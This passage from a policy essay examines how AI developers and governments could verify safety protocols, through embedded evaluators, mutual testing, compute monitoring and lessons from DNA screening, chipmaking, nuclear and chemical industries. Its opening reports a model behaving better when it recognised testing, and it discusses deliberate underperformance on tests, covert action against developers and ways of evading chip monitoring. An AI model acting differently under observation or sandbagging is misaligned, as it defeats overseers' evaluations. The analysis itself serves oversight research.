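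A model may also behave differently during a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's model showed awareness of being tested in about 13 per cent of test conversations with an automated auditor, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Such awareness is a bigger problem for tests of a model's tendencies than for tests of its knowledge, but a dishonest developer could still train a model to do badly on virology questions that it recognised as a test.

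Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the Sonnet results support its concern.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote in a passage quoted by The Indian Express. An evaluator at Moonshot could watch the virology test before release, read the raw answers and ask whether the company had tested its best model. That would fill many of the gaps that outside tests leave.

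Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders inspect its work. Six employees of the outside evaluator METR now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

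The biology reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access, can investigate only narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic would consider expanding these rights after the review. For now, Moonshot could not count on SecureBio to announce that Anthropic had broken the virology protocol.

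In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The programme it announced on 16 November is narrower. It gave four organisations (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to selected materials, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

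*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes four assessments of OpenAI. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. A joint protocol would need to check whether developers follow their own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers this at OpenAI.

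Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The same commentator, Zvi, thinks the labs have fallen short of their promise partly to protect their intellectual property. That is a legitimate problem, and it would be much worse with a foreign competitor. OpenAI won't let METR, an American non-profit, see everything, so it is very unlikely to admit an evaluator chosen by Moonshot.

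A more realistic arrangement would have METR check Anthropic and a Chinese institute check Moonshot. Each evaluator would send the other company only its conclusions. The Chinese institute would need a new legal right of access or Moonshot's consent. The companies would also have to trust each other's evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own, which already worries critics in the United States. Letting each side reject the other's nominee might help, but it could leave no evaluator acceptable to both.

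### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the findings, as OpenAI reported that August. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*. Claude often declined to answer factual questions, while the OpenAI models answered more of them but also made up more answers. OpenAI said the aim was to understand general tendencies, not to rank the models. It added that the tests were intentionally difficult and did not necessarily reflect real-world use.

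A competitor has the expertise and the motive to find weaknesses and, unlike an evaluator who hopes for another contract, nothing to lose by reporting them. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, so each company would need the right to repeat a test that it had failed. The 2025 exercise was voluntary and covered only released models, and neither company was checking whether the other had kept a promise. It is therefore better evidence that competitors can cooperate on testing than that they can check each other's compliance.

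If Anthropic and Moonshot tried the same thing, Anthropic could test Kimi's published parameters without asking. Moonshot would need special access to Claude, which Anthropic might refuse because of the distillation allegations. But a few hundred virology answers would be very little training data, and a trusted third party could withhold even those by running Moonshot's questions on Claude and returning only the score. Moonshot would still have better evidence than a press release.

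### Monitoring computing use

Tests and visits are less useful against a developer that hides an entire training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could detect a hidden run by monitoring the large collections of chips that such runs need. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

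Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared training runs happened as described and that it carried out no others. Suppose Moonshot reports training that should have kept a data centre busy for 60 days, but power meters show 90 days of heavy use. Moonshot would have to explain the other 30 days. To check the declared 60 days, inspectors could repeat small parts of the training on computers both sides trusted and compare the results. They would also have to look for data centres that Moonshot had not declared, perhaps using satellite images and help from intelligence agencies.

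Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three use equipment:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Because the layers are largely independent, several weak ones can combine into a stronger check. Two independent checks that each have a 15 per cent chance of catching a breach would together have about a 28 per cent chance, just above the 25 per cent in the first example. Six would have a 62 per cent chance. The real figure would probably be lower, since a company careful enough to falsify its power readings would also choose its staff carefully.

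The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A Moonshot engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could be prosecuted under China's secrecy laws. Americans also take risks. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with an outside partner. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

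The equipment is further from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round the chip and sensor layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Who supplies the equipment is also a political problem, because a Chinese company may suspect that a monitoring feature in an American-designed chip is spying for Washington. Solving these problems could help American companies sell more chips, because if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might be able to replace some blanket bans with narrower rules.

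Even a perfect system of this kind would miss some breaches of the virology protocol, because a developer can add specialised knowledge to an existing model with much less computing power than it needed to train the original. The project might never use thousands of chips.

### Is Chinese compliance impossible to verify?

David Sacks' claim that the United States "can't verify" Chinese promises is close to the truth today for a limit on training. Satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever it is training. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, agreeing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort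 to build those tools.

Predicting that the two sides can't check each other goes too far. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every practical difficulty they identified, including many tricks a cheating state might try. A plausible design may still fail when someone builds it, and they do not say when the equipment would be ready. But their paper gives engineers a list of problems to work on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification is impossible in principle.

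Sacks' claim is weakest for released models, because American and British officials have tested several Chinese ones and published their methods. Beijing has stronger grounds for complaint here, since its experts cannot test Claude or GPT-6 Astra in the same way.

### How much checking each protocol needs

Some promises hardly need checking because breaking them brings little gain and does the other side little harm. If Moonshot hides an incident, Anthropic is no worse off than it would have been without a protocol. Suppose Moonshot gains 1 by hiding an incident and loses 10 if caught. A 10% chance of detection would then be enough to cancel the gain, and the victim of an attack might well provide that chance, as Hugging Face did in July. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that incident notification was among the most practical starting points for the two governments.

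Near misses are harder to check, since nobody outside the company may ever learn of them. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reports. If that is even partly right, a partner relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed many incidents, though it would still have learned something from the ones OpenAI did report.

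| Protocol | What a cheat would gain | Best available check | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Less embarrassment and legal risk | Victims, security researchers and the recipient's own records | Little |
| Rules for isolating agents in tests | Some time and engineering cost | Evaluators inside the company; escaped agents | Some |
| Reported scores on a common test | A better reputation or an earlier release | Repeating the test on the released model | Some for open-weight models, more for closed ones |
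| Holding back a model above the threshold | Months of sales and users | Testing before the developer publishes the parameters | A good deal |
| Limits on training | Possibly the lead in the whole race | Whistleblowers and intelligence now; monitored chips later | The most |

A side that cheated on training limits would gain the most and be the hardest to catch with current methods. An agreement that began with these limits would rely on detection equipment that nobody has built. The Associated Press reported that Amodei, who eventually wants such a limit, told CBS that agreeing on a speed limit with China would probably be very difficult.

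Each company could partly check the other's compliance with the virology protocol. Anthropic could let an outside organisation run Moonshot's questions on Claude before release, and Moonshot could offer each new Kimi model as a hosted service for a few weeks before publishing its parameters. Neither step requires an inspector in the other company's offices. Either company could still keep a more dangerous model for internal use without the other knowing, so the protocol should cover only the models that each company releases.

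## How company protocols become international rules

Even if Anthropic and Moonshot could check each other well, their virology protocol would bind only two companies. DeepSeek could release a model that scored above the threshold the next day. Supporters of the developers-first route expect governments to take up a protocol that works, which would probably take five steps:

1. A few developers adopt the protocol. They may drop it once it costs them sales, and the most careless companies may never join.
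2. Buyers, insurers or auditors start to require it. A hospital choosing between Claude and Kimi could ask whether each had passed the test. But most customers care more about price and quality, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer.
3. A standards body writes it down, so that any company can run the test and any auditor can check it. The members may agree only on vague wording, or take so long that the test is out of date.
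4. National regulators cite the standard. A law might, for example, treat a company that passes the test as having met its legal duty. Lobbying or a change of government can end the effort, and a regulator with too few staff can't enforce the result.
5. States recognise each other's checks or sign an agreement. Washington might accept a result from a Chinese testing institute so that Moonshot need not take the test twice. Each government would have to trust the other's testers.

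World trade rules give the third step some legal weight. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, though they can depart from a standard that would not protect their national security.

Four older industries have tried parts of this route, with mixed results.

### Screening DNA orders

The most relevant precedent, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, also concerns biological weapons. Researchers order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and someone with enough skill could assemble it into a dangerous virus. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

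*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the screening of DNA orders spread. Some companies were already screening in 2006, when a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 the industry had what Nature called a "standards war". A group of German firms wanted human experts to help assess each order, while two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a list of dangerous sequences. Critics said the automated check was less effective than what many companies already did, and its sponsors withdrew it within months.

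On 19 November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol much like the German one. The five claimed to have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. One of them, GenScript, has its headquarters in China. American, German and Chinese competitors thus agreed on a common biosecurity protocol without waiting for a treaty.

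The US government published draft guidance eight days later and a final version in October 2010. Federal officials had been working on the subject since 2007, so the companies were less influential than the timing makes them look. The officials chose voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and would not have to build a regulator. According to Epstein and colleagues, some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already adopted.

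Only reputation and pressure from other members made companies comply. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that the IGSC now has 36 members and that GenScript screens its orders, although China appears to have issued no screening guidance. But some members did not screen consistently when outsiders tested the system with suspicious orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and writes that a provider that skips screening may win the order.

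The American government eventually used its spending power to require screening. By some estimates, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers with simulated attacks. Buyers that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

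The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 18 years after the IGSC published its protocol. It still doesn't cover private buyers, and a later administration could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who says a terrorist could order many fragments from different suppliers, each too short for screening, and join them together. It also quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who says it is uncertain whether NIST will get the money for its new duties.

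The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an international standard, ISO 20688-2, in 2024, but did not simply copy the IGSC protocol. According to the Chinese genetics company BGI (2024), its research arm and China's National Institute of Metrology developed the standard from an earlier Chinese one, over nearly five years of discussion and revision. Much of the standard concerns DNA quality. Producers "should" screen orders, but a producer that still has doubts after investigating a customer may choose whether to refuse the order or report it. Chinese experts can therefore lead work on a standard that includes biosecurity and win foreign support for it, which is encouraging for the virology test, although the standard's weak wording is less encouraging.

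No treaty requires companies to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The European Union and New Zealand have considered binding laws. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market rules could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. For example, GenScript would have to meet the American requirements to keep selling to federally funded laboratories, regardless of where the company is based.

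AI developers will find this harder to copy. A DNA company has to make and ship a physical product, and it loses customers if it loses certification. Moonshot can publish a model's parameters once for the whole world, including people who would never ask for a certificate. Holding back a leading model also costs far more than turning away an occasional suspicious order. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, which suggests they doubt that voluntary rules are enough even for DNA.

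### Cutting emissions from chip factories

Chipmakers provide a longer-running example of cooperation between American and Chinese companies. They use perfluorocompounds (PFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases, to etch circuits and clean equipment. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of national and regional industry associations, set a goal of cutting PFC emissions to at least 10 per cent below their 1995 level by the end of 2010. Its members made more than 90 per cent of the world's semiconductors, according to *International Activities*, a US Environmental Protection Agency web page. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used hardly any PFCs in 1995, so the Council let them measure their cuts from later years.

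The members beat the goal easily, cutting emissions by 32 per cent, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). The Council then set a goal of cutting emissions per square centimetre of silicon by 30 per cent by 2020. This was a weaker promise, because a growing industry could meet it while emitting more. If production doubled, the members could meet the goal even if total emissions rose by 40 per cent.

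China had no part in setting the first goal. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006) reports that China's industry association began discussing membership in 2001, but the Council and the American association complained about China in 2003, and the invitation to apply came only in June 2006. The Chinese association was still waiting for its government to approve the agreement. The EPA dates its entry to 2006, while the American association dates it to 2007. China then had to negotiate a climate goal of its own.

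Governments supplied much of the pressure. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered PFCs, so companies could expect regulation if they did nothing. The EPA describes its 1996 partnership with American chipmakers as a catalyst for similar programmes in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Japan's trade ministry also backed the 1999 agreement, according to edie's *Computer chip manufacturers to cut PFC emissions by 10 percent*, and several governments agreed to meet the Council at least once a year.

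The Council was less effective at checking results. It announced a slight rise in emissions per unit of silicon because one region had sent in wrong figures. The corrected data showed a fall of 7.1 per cent since 2010, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes*. American chipmakers were also about to switch to the EPA's reporting rules while everyone else kept an international method, which would make the figures harder to compare. A paper on the EPA's website (2016), written before the 2010 deadline, warned that emissions from chipmakers outside the agreement seemed to be rising ever faster.

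American and Chinese delegations both attended the Council's meeting in Geneva on 11 June 2026, despite the dispute over advanced chips (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). An industry body can apparently keep the two sides talking about a narrow subject even while their governments restrict trade in chips.

Emissions were an easier subject than AI, however. A chipmaker didn't get ahead of its competitors by releasing more gas, and it could report its total without revealing how it designed its chips. The Council could also give latecomers a different starting point, but Anthropic could not give Moonshot a higher virology threshold for being a latecomer, because a model that helps someone make a virus is equally dangerous no matter who built it.

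### After Chernobyl and Bhopal

The nuclear industry cooperated across the Cold War divide. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union in April 1986, Walter Marshall, who ran the main electricity producer in England and Wales, helped persuade operators from both sides to work together. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989.

WANO's members share reports of accidents and near misses, and they inspect one another's plants. In a peer review, engineers from other operators spend several weeks at a plant, watch its staff at work and write a confidential report. Confidentiality encourages hosts to be frank, but people living nearby may never learn that their plant did badly. Members agreed to more frequent reviews after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

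WANO cannot close a reactor, but its members cooperate partly because they know that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the older American body on which WANO drew. INPO has the backing of a government regulator that can close plants, and the industry's insurer considers INPO's ratings. These two pressures resemble the second and fourth steps of the route, but they depend on American institutions.

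In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl and before WANO existed, states adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their own safety measures and question one another about them. The convention did not turn WANO's reviews into law, so operators and governments have kept separate systems.

AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's exchange of near-miss reports more easily than its plant visits. Moonshot and Anthropic compete for customers, which Soviet and American power stations did not, and an engineer visiting either company for several weeks could learn a great deal. Nuclear plants were also licensed and easy to locate. But AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster would harm them all, since a serious attack by one company's AI agents could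 bring restrictions on the rest.

The chemical industry's response to disaster shows the danger of safety programmes without outside checks. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. At first, however, the association did not require independent certification or punish companies that did little.

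In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members, using emissions data that American plants had to publish under a 1986 law, adjusted for each chemical's toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Companies had not joined at random, so the programme may not have caused the slower improvement, but it did not deliver the gains its supporters had promised.

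In later work, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones, but in a separate study they found that members had far fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers may follow voluntary rules for isolating agents more faithfully than a rule to hold back a profitable model.

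The trade association began requiring independent certification in the 2000s, after American officials had introduced their own rules on preventing chemical accidents. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because another law had made companies publish their emissions. There is no comparable public record of the dangerous abilities of unreleased AI models.

| Industry | Company agreement | What governments had already done | What they did later |
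|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | 2009 | Begun work on US guidance in 2007 | Voluntary US guidance in 2010; a condition of US research funding in 2026 |
| Chipmaking gases | 1999 | Started a US partnership in 1996 and covered PFCs in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 | US emissions reporting rules |
| Nuclear power | 1989 | Adopted treaties on accident notification and assistance in 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 |
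| Chemicals | 1985 in Canada, 1988 in the US | Required US plants to publish toxic emissions from 1986 | US accident-prevention rules in the 1990s |

In these industries, governments were usually already working on the problem, and companies filled in technical detail or tried to pre-empt a law. States never took a protocol that companies had written alone and turned it into a treaty. This favours working on company protocols and government rules for AI at the same time. It also suggests that developers will have more influence over how to run a test than over whether states require one.

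### Where a protocol could go now

An American protocol would most naturally go from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to CAISI, the government testing centre. SAFA could develop a virology test with its three founders, and CAISI could then use it in pre-release reviews. The government could also refuse to buy models that had not passed, much as it now does with DNA suppliers. SAFA might need that help because it has announced no penalties of its own.

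The people being considered to lead SAFA would give it close ties to Washington. According to 李, they include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Such appointments could help CAISI adopt SAFA's tests, but Moonshot might reasonably see the result as American policy.

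ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are more neutral venues. Their joint committee on AI has American and Chinese members, and each country has one vote. The committee has produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. Auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, but it does not require the company to show that its model falls below any particular level of danger.

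China is active in these committees. Its market regulator claims to have led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the state media outlet Global Times. Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities. "Led" could mean anything from making the first proposal to doing most of the drafting, and the figure doesn't show how many companies follow the standards. China has also worked with several other countries on a proposed guideline for generative AI, but the risks the regulator names are deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, not biological weapons.

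The bigger difficulty with ISO is that it is slow. If a virology test took nearly five years, as the DNA standard did, models would have outgrown it before publication. ISO/IEC could instead standardise the parts that change slowly, such as how many attempts a model gets, whether testers switch off refusals and how they report the margin of error. A smaller body could keep the questions secret and replace them every few months. Anthropic and Moonshot could then compare scores without a large committee having to approve each question.

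The EU has gone further than anyone else in turning developers' practices into regulation. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and independent experts drafted a code of practice with advice from companies and others. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. They must all consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of this resembles the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

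Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign must show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The Act still applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and its safety duties also cover the most capable open-weight models. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

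Anthropic and Moonshot could avoid some of the obstacles to the virology protocol by each sending a report to the same European office, in the same format, instead of to each other. Each would have a legal reason to report and would not have to give its secrets to a competitor. Moonshot would still need to satisfy Chinese rules on sending data abroad. The EU could also do little about a model that a company publishes elsewhere and never offers in Europe, even though people in Europe could download it.

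The United Nations has more members but much less power over companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. It also created an annual dialogue between governments, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. That opposition makes the UN unlikely to adopt a binding threshold, even though Beijing prefers to work through the UN. The panel could still help by judging whether a test measures the danger its designers claim it does.

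Other countries want something stronger, and on 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. China's own organisation, WAICO, could recommend a test to its members, but accepting results from an ISO/IEC method would be more useful, because a developer could then show the same score in Washington and Shanghai.

States can also adopt a rule without joining the group that wrote it. Berman gives the example of the Australia Group, whose 42 members coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Singapore is not a member but uses the group's list of controlled goods in its own law. Beijing might similarly prefer to put a virology threshold into a Chinese standard, under a Chinese name, rather than endorse an American one.

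### Delay and rival standards

A company protocol can give politicians a reason to delay a law. Officials kept the American DNA guidance voluntary in 2010, and Congress still has not made screening compulsory for everyone. Berman reports that California's governor vetoed a screening bill partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best answer to an international problem. SAFA could have the same effect if members of Congress decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

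It is hard to know how much of the delay the companies caused. In 2006 an official advisory board said that scientists did not agree on how to identify dangerous sequences, so an early law might have been bad. Major American DNA companies now support legislation covering the whole market, according to NTI. They have already paid for screening and don't want competitors to save money by skipping it. If Anthropic and OpenAI built a virology test into every release, they might want a law for the same reason. A protocol is most likely to delay a law if it has no outside checks, because politicians can then point to it without knowing whether it works. The signatories could reduce that risk by publishing who passed and giving the protocol an expiry date, after which they must renew it or ask governments for a law.

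The other danger is that SAFA and Chinese bodies write different sets of rules. The DNA companies settled their dispute over standards within months, but they sold to many of the same customers and could see that one proposal was weaker. American and Chinese AI developers share fewer customers, and their governments mean different things by "safety".

The two countries had such a dispute in 2003, when China ordered that wireless devices sold there use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the one used elsewhere. The United States objected, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. In 2006 WAPI failed to win approval as an international standard. Manufacturers had a strong reason to want a single standard, because a laptop has to connect to networks in every country its owner visits. But Moonshot's AI model Kimi works equally well whether Moonshot tested it under American rules, Chinese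 rules or none, so market pressure alone probably won't make the two countries' AI rules converge.

Some differences between the two countries' rules would do little harm. China could keep its rules on political content and the United States could keep its own reporting system, provided that both accepted the same method for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons. The worst outcome would be two biological tests with different thresholds, because a developer could choose the easier one and truthfully say that its model had passed. Anthropic and Moonshot would have the best chance of avoiding this if they proposed a common method to ISO/IEC before SAFA and its Chinese counterparts each settled on their own.
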